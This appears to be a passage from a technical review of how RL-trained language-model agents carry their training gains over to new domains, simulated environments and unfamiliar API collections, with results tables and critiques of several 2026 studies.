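If ClawGym-Bench counts as the training domain, the smaller model's carry-over with the harnesses held constant is 68% on PinchBench and 18% on JobBench-Easy. The larger model's is 41% and 30%. RL in one kind of office work therefore helped with other kinds in every case, but the share of the gain that carried over varied widely.

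Some of this variation comes from difficulty. JobBench-Easy is so hard that the smaller base model scores only 7%, so a gain of 6 points nearly doubles its score. On the log-odds scale, carry-over to JobBench-Easy is 44% instead of 18%. The benchmarks also overlap in subject, since all of them involve files and documents, and nobody has measured how much they differ. PinchBench is probably a modest domain shift. JobBench-Easy changes both the domain and the difficulty, so low carry-over there doesn't prove that the skills fail to transfer.

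### Which change costs more?

The last table is close to the four-cell grid, with Claude Code in place of new tools. For the smaller model, changing the domain to PinchBench reduced the training gain by 11 points, and changing the harness to Claude Code reduced it by 23. For the larger model, the reductions were 14 and 12 points. With JobBench-Easy as the new domain, the domain change reduces the gain more than the harness change does for both models.

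In all these pairings the two losses overlap. For the smaller model on PinchBench, the interaction is +18 points, which may have little to do with transfer. On ClawGym-Bench, the smaller base model scored 18.1% in the custom combinations, which include meaningless tool names and useless tools, but 33.9% in Claude Code. Part of its 34.7-point gain probably came from learning to cope with awkward harnesses, a skill that an agent needs less in Claude Code.

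The sandbox of Lv and colleagues measures tool changes more cleanly but includes no pure domain change for comparison. Their RL agent lost 3.5 points when the subject and all 12 tools changed but the plan stayed the same, and 48 points when the subject stayed the same but the tools' dependencies were reversed. A tester could therefore make tool shift look harmless or disastrous by choosing which tools to change and how. PinchBench and JobBench-Easy show that the same is true of domain shift.

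There is no general answer yet to whether new tools or new domains hurt performance more, but these studies support narrower predictions. An RL agent that has mastered its tools will probably cope with new names and clear error messages. It will likely do much worse if a familiar tool no longer does what it used to, or if the steps of a task must be done in a different order.

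## What tests show when an agent moves to a new simulated environment

Moving an agent from an online shop to a simulated kitchen changes both the domain and the tools, so a test can show how much of the training gain survives but not which change caused a loss. Two groups ran such tests in early 2026, both using GRPO and text-based simulators. Xi and colleagues found small average gains in unfamiliar environments, while Liu and colleagues found mostly losses.

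### Five environments, trained in one and tested in all

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one environment at a time, then tested every agent in all five. The environments were WebShop; ALFWorld, a household simulator; BabyAI, a grid world; SearchQA, where the agent answers factual questions using a search engine; and TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items with commands such as get and craft. Each test set had between 90 and 400 tasks, and the agents attempted every task eight times with a limit of 20 turns.

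The top row below gives the scores before RL, and the other rows give the change in points after RL. Each cell shows the 3B model first and the 7B model second.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL (score) | 15.3 / 28.6 | 23.7 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.2 / 26.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
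| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

The in-domain gains average 50.7 points for the 3B model and 41.5 for the 7B model. In unfamiliar environments, the gains average 3.32 and 3.44 points, only 6.6% and 8.3% as large. After RL in one environment, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell. Many of these changes are only a point or two, which could easily be noise, and Xi and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training seeds.

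The size of the gain depended largely on where the agent was tested. For both models, RL in any of the other environments raised scores on TextCraft and BabyAI. SearchQA and ALFWorld scores did not rise on average for either model. Xi and colleagues suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI require less background knowledge, while SearchQA and ALFWorld validate actions strictly and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. This can't be the full explanation, because they describe TextCraft and ALFWorld identically on five properties, including strict validation, sparse rewards and the need for world knowledge. TextCraft's error messages may be more helpful, but the five properties don't include the quality of error messages.

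### From searching to shopping

The 7B agent trained in SearchQA gained 18.5 points in WebShop, the largest transfer in the table. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the searching that both environments require. In one WebShop task they describe, the base model pastes the whole instruction into the search bar, gets many irrelevant products and chooses something from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right item.

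Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, as RL in WebShop added only 2 points in SearchQA. This is partly because there is less to gain in SearchQA, where even direct RL training added only 15 points, compared with 58 in WebShop. When the 7B agent moved from SearchQA to WebShop, it got 32% of the gain from training directly in the target environment, compared with 14% in the opposite direction. For the 3B model, the figures are 11% and 12%, so the asymmetry disappears.

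The 3B results also weaken the search explanation. Among the 3B agents trained outside WebShop, the one trained in BabyAI, where there is nothing to search for, scored highest on WebShop. Its score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while the agent trained in SearchQA reached 23.0. Perhaps the smaller model first needed to learn something more basic, such as issuing one valid action at a time, which it could learn in BabyAI as well as with a search engine.

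Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the agents' failed attempts into eight categories. In WebShop, forgetting earlier results or repeating finished steps made up 4.3% of errors for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, guessing without evidence was about equally common among agents trained there and agents trained elsewhere, at 23.8% and 21.2%, so it is a general weakness of the agents rather than a failure to transfer. On one SearchQA question, an agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck repeating nearly the same search and getting the same results. The agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but it recovered by making its queries more specific.

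### Does a supplied list of actions explain the BabyAI result?

RL in BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. This drop is far larger than the margin of error for 200 test tasks, although an unlucky training run could have contributed. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list, became worse at reasoning over many steps, and couldn't produce valid actions in environments without one.

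Giving a model a list of possible actions changes how it chooses what to do. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compares models in ALFWorld with and without such a list. With the list, all the models more often revised their choices and weighed several actions within a single step. Without it, 50% of one model's actions failed, as did 65% of another's. This makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that training with a list harms transfer.

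Two students on an RL course at Stanford tested that directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI for 300 GRPO updates, once with the list at every turn and once with only general examples of the action format. Both versions improved by about the same amount, from 27.3% to 32.1% with the list and to 32.3% without it. The students then hid the list during testing:

| BabyAI score | List shown | List hidden | Loss |
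|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.3% | 18.8% | 8.5 points |
| Trained with the list | 32.1% | 27.3% | 4.8 points |
| Trained without the list | 32.3% | 28.1% | 4.2 points |

The agent trained with the list didn't collapse, and its score fell less than the base model's. In ALFWorld, the base model and both trained agents scored 1.3%, and adding a BabyAI-style list to the prompts made no difference.

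This was a small course project, with one training run per condition, 50 BabyAI games and 80 ALFWorld games. The ALFWorld score of 1.3% is one game solved out of 80, so it had almost no room to fall. In Xi and colleagues' study, the base model of the same size scored 13.2% on ALFWorld and dropped to 4.5% after BabyAI training. The students' agents also gained only 5 points in BabyAI, compared with 25 in the original study, which is well within the margin of error for 50 games. Agents that learned so little may not have had a chance to become dependent on the list. The students also did not test the 7B model or WebShop, where the sharp drop occurred.

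An alternative proposal is that BabyAI teaches an agent to act on the nearest visible object. In one ALFWorld game, the task was to heat an apple and throw it away. The agent found no apple in the fridge, took a potato and got stuck trying to use it. But the untrained model was just as unsuccessful in ALFWorld, so this example can't show that BabyAI training caused the mistake.

The original results are stronger evidence against the list explanation. The 3B agent also trained with the list, yet its WebShop score rose by 13 points. The 7B agent improved in TextCraft and slightly in ALFWorld, neither of which supplies a list. If dependence on the list were a general problem, it should have lowered those scores too. It may still have contributed to the one large fall. Checking this would require training the 7B model in BabyAI with and without the list, using several seeds, and testing all the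 agents in WebShop.

### Training in more than one environment

Xi and colleagues also trained each 7B agent further in a second environment, which gave 20 ordered pairs of environments. Scores in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after further training in SearchQA.

The paper says that agents trained in one environment and then a second perform at least as well in the second as agents trained only there. Its table doesn't support this very well, since the score is lower in 15 of the 20 pairs and the average deficit is 2.3 points. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, while one trained only in BabyAI scored 88.8. Most agents learned the second environment nearly as well as if they had started there, but the earlier training gave them no general advantage.

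The more relevant question for transfer is how the agents did in the three environments they had never trained in. Averaged over all 20 pairs, they scored 3.8 points above the base model. After one environment, the average was 3.4. A second training environment therefore added almost nothing on average, although individual pairs varied from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 5:

| Order of training | Average gain in the three unseen environments |
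|---|---|
| ALFWorld, then SearchQA | +15.1 |
| SearchQA, then ALFWorld | +10.8 |
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | +7.5 |
| ALFWorld, then WebShop | −4.9 |
| BabyAI, then SearchQA | +3.2 |
| SearchQA, then BabyAI | −1.8 |

The training order seems to matter a great deal. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to difficulty. BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little, so an agent that starts with BabyAI moves from easy to hard. But each order has only one reported result, so random variation between training runs may account for part of the difference. A team that wants to use this finding should repeat the training in both orders before choosing one.

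Adding BabyAI training consistently lowered agents' WebShop scores. The TextCraft agent's score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 and the ALFWorld agent's from 34.3 to 25.7, while the SearchQA agent lost only 3 points and remained far above the base model. When the BabyAI agent received search training afterwards, its WebShop score recovered from 10.3 to 33.7. So the harm isn't permanent, and earlier search training seems to protect against it.

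In a final experiment, Xi and colleagues trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed at random. Both methods gave similar final scores, though sequential training led to somewhat more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. This result is useful to developers who know which environments their agent will work in, but it can't show whether mixed training helps in a new environment, because the experiment held none out for testing.

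### Four environments and mostly losses

Liu and colleagues at Meta used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments. WebShop and ALFWorld appear again, along with SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid). RL started from either a plain checkpoint with no extra SFT or a warmed-up checkpoint with 100 steps of SFT on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They added the warm-up because the plain checkpoint was too weak in SciWorld for RL to work.

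The table gives success rates in percent. Scores in parentheses are in-domain.

| Checkpoint and RL environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no RL | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Plain, ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Plain, WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
| Plain, Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| Warmed-up, no RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
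| Warmed-up, ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Warmed-up, WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Warmed-up, Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| Warmed-up, SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

RL lowered 16 of the 18 scores in other environments and raised the other two, both in Sokoban, by 1.5 and 0.3 points. Agents trained from the plain checkpoint gained an average of 35.6 points in-domain and lost 9.5 elsewhere, a carry-over of −27%. Those trained from the warmed-up checkpoint gained 36.3 and lost 4.4, a carry-over of −12%.

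These falls also bear on the argument about action lists. In the example prompts that Liu and colleagues publish, all four environments give the agent a list of admissible actions, though SciWorld's has templates such as "open OBJ" and a separate list of objects. An agent that moved between these environments therefore always had a list, but its score still usually fell.

### What makes a good training environment?

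Liu and colleagues looked for a pattern in how the damage varied with the training environment. By rank sum, SciWorld was the best environment for training from the warmed-up checkpoint, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism doesn't explain this order, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less damage than training on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores.

They propose that a good training environment has two properties. It shows the agent a lot of information at each step, so the agent has to pick out what matters, and its tasks demand long plans. They measured both on 128 attempts per environment by the warmed-up checkpoint:

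| Environment | Average characters per state | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures, while WebShop has shorter attempts and ALFWorld has shorter states. But four environments are very few for a correlation, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

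The measure of planning is also doubtful, because every failed attempt counts as 50 steps. The warmed-up checkpoint failed about 82% of SciWorld tasks, so failures account for roughly 41 steps of the 43.5-step average. That average mainly reflects how often the starting model fails, which could be due to long plans, unfamiliar commands or confusion. Counting the steps in a reference solution would be more informative.

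The Sokoban and SciWorld agents may instead have forgotten less because they had learned less. To check this, Liu and colleagues continued training until the in-domain gains were larger. The in-domain gain of the Sokoban agent trained from the warmed-up checkpoint rose from 36 to 68 points, but its scores fell to 17.5% in ALFWorld and 9.7% in SciWorld. The WebShop agent scored 17.0% and 13.8%, so the Sokoban agent no longer had an advantage across these two environments, which neither agent had trained in during RL. When training started from the plain checkpoint, the Sokoban agent still did better in ALFWorld, scoring 19.2% compared with the WebShop agent's 10.8%.

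Many of the rankings depend on small differences. For instance, agents trained on SciWorld scored 35.8% on WebShop, while those trained on Sokoban scored 34.0%. The WebShop test has 500 tasks, so if the agents attempted each task once, the margin of error on that 1.8-point difference is about 6 points. The ranking can't establish that richer, harder environments preserve more, though the idea is worth testing.

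### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues tested one half of their idea by making states richer without changing the tasks. They added unneeded objects, such as a dusty jar, to ALFWorld; advertisements and useless product details to WebShop pages; and rubble or broken crates beyond the walls to Sokoban descriptions. The extra text appeared in about half of the training attempts. The amount needs tuning, because a little had no visible effect and too much made the training tasks hard to learn.

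The next table shows how much an agent's score changed after RL, in percentage points, averaged across the environments it did not encounter during RL. It also includes agents that Liu and colleagues trained and tested without step-by-step reasoning.

| Checkpoint and RL environment | Ordinary RL | With irrelevant text | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ALFWorld | −8.9 | −6.0 | −19.3 |
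| Plain, WebShop | −7.4 | −4.8 | −6.2 |
| Plain, Sokoban | −12.4 | −7.1 | −13.5 |
| Warmed-up, ALFWorld | −6.7 | −5.5 | −22.5 (no SciWorld score) |
| Warmed-up, WebShop | −4.7 | −0.3 | −8.7 |
| Warmed-up, Sokoban | −3.7 | −2.5 | −11.8 |
| Warmed-up, SciWorld | −2.2 | not tested | −7.2 |

Adding irrelevant text to the states reduced the average performance loss in all six comparisons and barely reduced in-domain gains. This is better evidence than the correlation because only the states changed. However, the agents still scored below their starting checkpoint in 14 of the 15 individual tests, so the method prevents some of the damage but does not produce positive transfer. It may also work for a reason other than richness, since an agent trained on varied text has less opportunity to rely on exact wording.

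The January 2026 version of the paper overstates some of these improvements. It expresses each one as the total rise in OOD success divided by the total without the added text. For the warmed-up checkpoint, this formula reproduces the printed figures. For the plain checkpoint, it doesn't:

| RL environment, plain checkpoint | Printed improvement | Calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 32.6% | 19.9% |
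| WebShop | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Sokoban | 42.5% | 29.6% |

All three improvements remain positive, so the conclusion survives, but they are about a third smaller than printed.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains the agent to predict what the environment will return as well as to choose actions. After ordinary GRPO in ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct succeeded in 5.7% of WebShop tasks. With the added prediction training, it succeeded in 10.8%, and its partial-credit score rose from 13.2 to 44.8. The agent evidently got much closer to the right product but still rarely bought exactly what the user wanted. Prediction training helped relative to ordinary GRPO, but without the untrained model's score, it is unclear whether either agent improved on its starting point.

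### SFT warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

After RL in one environment, the model lost less performance in others that the warm-up had covered. After RL in Sokoban, the plain checkpoint's WebShop score fell by 19.4 points, while the warmed-up checkpoint's fell by only 4.3. After RL in WebShop, their ALFWorld scores fell by 15.0 and 4.9 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues took the warm-up's ALFWorld and WebShop examples from the plain checkpoint's own attempts, including failed ones. Merely seeing more of an environment before RL seems to have helped the model retain what it could already do there.

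Sokoban was not part of the warm-up. RL in ALFWorld or WebShop raised Sokoban scores slightly when it started from the plain checkpoint, but lowered them by 4 or 5 points when it started from the warmed-up one. Warm-up thus seems to shift the losses to environments it leaves out. ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld are not strictly OOD for the warmed-up agents, which had already seen them during SFT. Only Sokoban is strictly OOD for these agents, and all three that were trained in other environments got worse at it.

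The January version's warm-up table also disagrees with its main results on how the ALFWorld agents perform in WebShop. The table lists success rates of 10.8% for the plain checkpoint and 17.8% for the warmed-up one, while the main results list 15.2% and 30.5%. By the table's figures, RL removed 69% of the plain checkpoint's WebShop success and 54% of the warmed-up checkpoint's. Using the main results instead would lower those losses to 56% and 20%, making warm-up look more useful.

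Agents can succeed without step-by-step reasoning in the environment where they train. When training started from the plain checkpoint, an agent trained in ALFWorld to give only actions succeeded in 77% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly more than the 73% for an agent that reasoned first. But it succeeded in only 0.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its own environment. The exception is WebShop training from the plain checkpoint, where the agent without reasoning did slightly better in other environments because its Sokoban score rose.

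The printed effects of turning off reasoning are again wrong. They include drops in out-of-distribution success of as much as 234%, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100%. Calculated from the printed scores, the drop for the warmed-up checkpoint is between 22% and 81%, depending on the training environment.

Even the corrected figures can't show how much of the harm happened during training. Agents trained without reasoning are also tested without it, but Liu and colleagues compare all agents with the same base scores. Separating the effects of training and testing would require a base model tested without reasoning. If that model also scores close to zero in WebShop, then the unfamiliar task requires reasoning and RL did little extra damage.

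### Why do the two studies disagree?

Part of the answer is where the agents took their tests. Xi and colleagues included TextCraft and BabyAI, where every agent trained elsewhere improved. Without those two as test environments, the average OOD gain of the 7B model falls from 3.4 points to 0.8, and that of the 3B model from 3.3 to 2.0. That brings the studies closer but doesn't explain why one finds large losses. WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both, which makes a more direct comparison possible:

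| Starting model | ALFWorld score, before and after RL in WebShop | WebShop score, before and after RL in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3B | 13.2 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 21.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B | 26.6 → 24.1 | 28.6 → 34.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, plain | 25.8 → 10.8 | 34.4 → 15.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, warmed-up | 21.9 → 17.0 | 38.3 → 30.5 |

A low baseline probably helped the 3B model. Its score had little room to fall, and any improvement in basic skills such as following the action format would raise it. But the 7B model and the plain Llama checkpoint started at about the same level and had very different results, so the baseline can't be the main cause of that difference.

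The starting checkpoint matters. Brief SFT on the same Llama model reduced the loss by 10 points in ALFWorld and 11 in WebShop. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have been trained on more agent-like data before RL, which could have protected it similarly, but neither study tests this.

The two studies also differed in harness and reward. Xi and colleagues' agents worked from the full history of each attempt. Liu and colleagues' published prompts include a list of admissible actions and only the last few observations. Liu and colleagues rewarded only complete success, with a small penalty for invalid actions. In Xi and colleagues' study, WebShop gave partial credit during training and perhaps in the reported scores as well, so an agent could gain points on WebShop without buying the right product more often.

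Training both models in WebShop and ALFWorld with the same harness and reward would show whether the model or the setup is responsible for the difference in results. Until someone does that, neither the average gain nor the average loss is a safe prediction for a different agent. A developer can still expect that most of the gain from training will not transfer to a new environment.

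## What tests show when an agent meets an unfamiliar collection of APIs

Agents have done better when the new environment is another collection of APIs (application programming interfaces), the functions that an app or online service offers to other software. Shops, mail services and calendars all offer APIs, so these tests are closer to most commercial uses of agents than tests in a simulated kitchen are. Four studies from 2026 each introduced a training method or environment and tested agents on unfamiliar APIs before and after training with it. Scores rose in 24 of 25 comparisons. A fifth study compared two kinds of RL.

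### The training environments

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do customer support for a fictional online seller of computer parts. The agent has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and promotions. In one task, it has to check whether the parts in an order fit together, recommend a different case if the motherboard won't fit, and work out the new price. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and another language model checks the agent's final reply against them. The reward is the share of criteria met, but a test task counts as solved only if the reply meets all of them. After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, the solve rate of GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 held-out tasks.

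In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn programming problems into environments. In one, the agent must find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see. One tool returns the length of the list and the target, another returns the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. The collection has about 13,000 environments, which average 6.5 tools and 44 steps each. Training with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 30.1% to 81.0% on environments left out of training.

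Gao and colleagues trained ToolMaster on requests that need real web services. The agent first imitated DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model that tried out tools on sample inputs before relying on them. They then trained the agent with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's in-domain score rose from 43.4% to 66.4%.

In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained only the part of an agent that chooses tools. Their model searches a repository of about 16,000 tools and picks the ones a task needs. In the AppWorld test, GPT-5 mini then writes and runs the code that calls them, so any improvement must come from choosing better tools.

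In the fifth study, Fang and colleagues trained their agents on AppWorld itself.

### What is new in each benchmark

How unfamiliar AppWorld is to an agent depends on the agent's training. Only the Amazon and Gmail apps are new to Fang and colleagues' agents, while every app is new to Dai and colleagues' agents. AppWorld has 473 functions, including ten for looking up documentation and finishing tasks, though Mehta and colleagues report a total of 457. Tasks need 9.5 functions on average and up to 26. The success check inspects the final state of the apps, so an agent can pass by any route that produces the right result.

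The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has more than 2,200 test cases. A simple case needs one correct call, and a parallel case needs several in the same turn. BFCL also has multi-turn tests, which would be more relevant to agents, but none of the five studies reports results on them.

τ²-bench and its predecessor, τ-bench, test customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks things up in a database, and has to satisfy the request without breaking the company's policy. For an agent that has only practised on programming puzzles, the conversation is as new as the tools.

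Toolathlon (Tool Decathlon) is the broadest of these tests, with 604 tools from 32 applications. Its 108 tasks include managing a Kubernetes deployment (software running across a group of servers), grading assignments and synchronising stock records between databases. A task takes about 20 turns on average, and a program checks the outcome.

Gao and colleagues tested agents on two other tool collections, ToolHop and TMDB. ToolHop has more than 3,000 tools that run locally, and an answer passes if it contains the correct result. TMDB offers more than 50 functions for a film database, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent fulfilled the request.

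The table gives success rates in percent. The last two rows compare ordinary GRPO with Fang and colleagues' method, ToolCompass, because they don't report scores for the untrained models.

| Study and model | What is new in the test | Before | After | Gain | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, GLM 4.6 | τ²-bench Retail: another shop's tools, data and policy | 68.7 | 76.1 | +7.4 | Not given |
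| Same | Toolathlon: 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 | +6.8 | Not given |
| Same | BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0 | 95.5 | +4.5 | Not given |
| Same | BFCL, simple calls | 91.5 | 93.5 | +2.0 | Not given |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | τ-bench retail: a shop and its customers | 4.5 | 7.6 | +3.1 | 3 |
| Same | τ²-bench: customer service | 14.9 | 15.5 | +0.6 | 3 |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | τ-bench retail | 41.4 | 54.4 | +13.0 | 1 |
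| Same | τ²-bench | 24.7 | 30.7 | +6.0 | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | TMDB: a film database | 69.0 | 86.0 | +17.0 | Not given |
| Same | ToolHop: multi-step questions | 16.7 | 37.4 | +20.7 | Not given |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | TMDB | 79.0 | 82.0 | +3.0 | Not given |
| Same | ToolHop | 38.6 | 45.0 | +6.4 | Not given |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | AppWorld: all apps | 13.3 | 33.4 | +20.1 | Not given |
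| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | AppWorld: all apps | 15.2 | 37.2 | +22.0 | Not given |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | AppWorld: Amazon and Gmail | 56.8 (GRPO) | 64.8 | +7.9 | 3 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld: Amazon and Gmail | 61.2 (GRPO) | 70.0 | +8.9 | 3 |

Carry-over varies widely. For the customer-support agent, it is 65% on τ²-bench Retail and 60% on Toolathlon. The 32-billion-parameter CodeGym agent gained 51 points in-domain, so its carry-over is 26% on τ-bench retail and 12% on τ²-bench. ToolMaster's carry-over is 74% on TMDB and 90% on ToolHop with the 7B model, but 16% and 34% with the 8B model, which started from much higher scores.

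Not all of these gains come from RL. ToolMaster's gains include those from its imitation stage, and in-domain the RL stage added only 6.7 of the 22.9 points. Du and colleagues compared the methods more directly on six unfamiliar tests, three of which covered customer service. The base model averaged 42.3, the RL agent 49.6, and an agent fine-tuned on a stronger model's successful attempts 47.9, so imitation gained about three quarters as much as RL. They write that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) led to marked degradation on unfamiliar tasks, but only the agent trained to imitate the reference programs scored below the base model, with an average of 41.3.

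### How far did the customer-support agent travel?

Surge AI built Corecraft and employs all six of the study's authors. The company makes environments for training and evaluating advanced models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that training in them improves performance elsewhere. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. They didn't train a second agent in a cheaper or less realistic version, a comparison they list as future work, so the experiment can't show whether the transfer came from those properties or from RL on tool use in general. CodeGym is neither realistic nor written by experts, yet training in it also raised τ²-bench scores for four of five models.

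τ²-bench Retail is the nearest of the four targets. Both environments are online shops where the agent looks up customer records and applies the seller's rules. The exact tools differ, but the job is largely the same. The result is good evidence that an agent can move from one retailer to another, and weaker evidence that it could move to, say, a hospital.

BFCL tests a skill that every Corecraft task requires, though its subject is different. The base model already made over 90% of its calls correctly. The 4.5-point gain on parallel calls is more impressive than it sounds because it halved the remaining errors. Mehta and colleagues don't give the number of cases. If there were 200, the margin of error would be about 5 points.

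Toolathlon is the most convincing test of transfer because few of its tasks resemble customer support. Only 11 of the 108 involve e-commerce. Over three runs, the trained agent succeeded on 83 attempts and the base model on 61. Only 10 of the trained agent's successes were on e-commerce tasks, so at least 12 of the 22 additional successes came from other kinds of task, even if the base model solved no e-commerce tasks.

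The true gain on Toolathlon could be close to zero. Mehta and colleagues report 18.8 ± 2.2% and 25.6 ± 0.6%, but these ranges cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Given the variation between tasks, which can be calculated from their pass rates, the margin of error on the 6.8-point gain is about 10 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated, and about 7 if their correlation is 0.5.

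The number of tasks the agent solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, a more useful result for a company that needs reliability. The agent also used more turns per task, 33, up from 28. Mehta and colleagues say the gains were broadest in categories with a structure like Corecraft's, such as retrieving data in several steps. But they break down results by category only for the trained agent, so readers can't check where it improved.

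### Grouping tools by function

Ordinary GRPO leaves the model's internal representations of tool calls grouped by app. Fang and colleagues designed ToolCompass to group them by function instead, so that practice with one app's search tool helps with another's.

For each tool call, ToolCompass takes the model's internal state at the last token of the call and converts it into a vector z of length 1. Each function class k, such as listing items or sending messages, has a prototype vector μ_k, also of length 1. The similarity between the two determines the probability that the call belongs to the class:

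p(k | z) = exp(μ_k · z / 0.4) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / 0.4)

One training term raises the probability of each call's correct class, which pulls together the representations of calls that do the same thing in different apps. A second term pushes different classes apart. The method adds both terms to the usual GRPO objective with a small weight, and the prototypes move gradually as the representations change. It needs labels only for the training tools and discards the prototypes after training, so the deployed agent runs exactly as before.

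On tasks that need Amazon or Gmail, ToolCompass beat ordinary GRPO by 8 to 9 points. The comparison with other training methods is more informative. These are the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rates:

| Training method | Familiar apps | Amazon or Gmail needed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| RL with rewards for matching reference calls | 69.1% | 54.0% |
| GRPO and a classifier for function labels | 69.1% | 57.3% |
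| GRPO and a contrastive loss on function labels | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% |

Rewarding the agent for matching reference calls raised scores by 11 points on familiar apps but lowered them by 3 on new ones. The classifier used the same labels as ToolCompass but helped almost exclusively on familiar apps. The contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of calls with the same label and pushes others apart, helped mainly on new apps. How the labels shape the representations therefore matters, and a method can score very well on familiar apps without helping on new ones.

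With ToolCompass, agents still do worse on new apps than on familiar ones. It helped the smaller model more with familiar apps than with new ones, so the gap grew from 1.5 points to 5.9. For the larger model, the gap shrank slightly, from 9.7 points to 8.2. AppWorld groups tasks into scenarios, each with several variants, and the smaller ToolCompass agent solved every variant in only 29.5% of the scenarios with new apps.

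Fang and colleagues trained an agent with GRPO on FTRL, the other benchmark in their study, and tested it on AppWorld. It succeeded in 53.0% of tasks, 4 points below the agent trained on AppWorld itself. This result is also hard to interpret without the base model's score before training. The training may have transferred very well, or the base model could already have scored about 50%.

### Trying out a tool before relying on it

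Agents often fail with new tools for mundane reasons, such as passing an argument the tool doesn't have. One ToolHop question asks how many more letters there are in one person's first name than in the first name of another person's sibling. An agent trained with ToolRL, an RL method that competes with ToolMaster, called a family-relationship tool with a nonexistent argument named `output_format`. It removed the argument, then made the same mistake with a second tool and eventually gave up. ToolMaster first checked that the tool for extracting first names worked, then found the sibling and counted the letters correctly.

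Gao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort failures on ToolHop into incomplete tool chains, failed executions and reasoning errors. ToolMaster's largest improvement was in failed executions, which include wrong arguments. It also chose tools better, calling 81% of the required tools, compared with 66% for the untrained model and 63% for ToolRL.

To test whether trial calls help with unfamiliar tools in particular, one experiment compared ToolMaster with an agent trained on demonstrations without those calls. Tools were grouped by whether their documentation had low, medium or high similarity to that of the training tools. ToolMaster's calls succeeded more often than the other agent's in all three groups, by wider margins in the low and high groups. On 330 questions that needed tools from all three groups, the comparison agent favoured the tools most like those it was trained on, while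 ToolMaster used all three groups about equally. ToolMaster's advantage in accuracy was larger on questions with unfamiliar tools.

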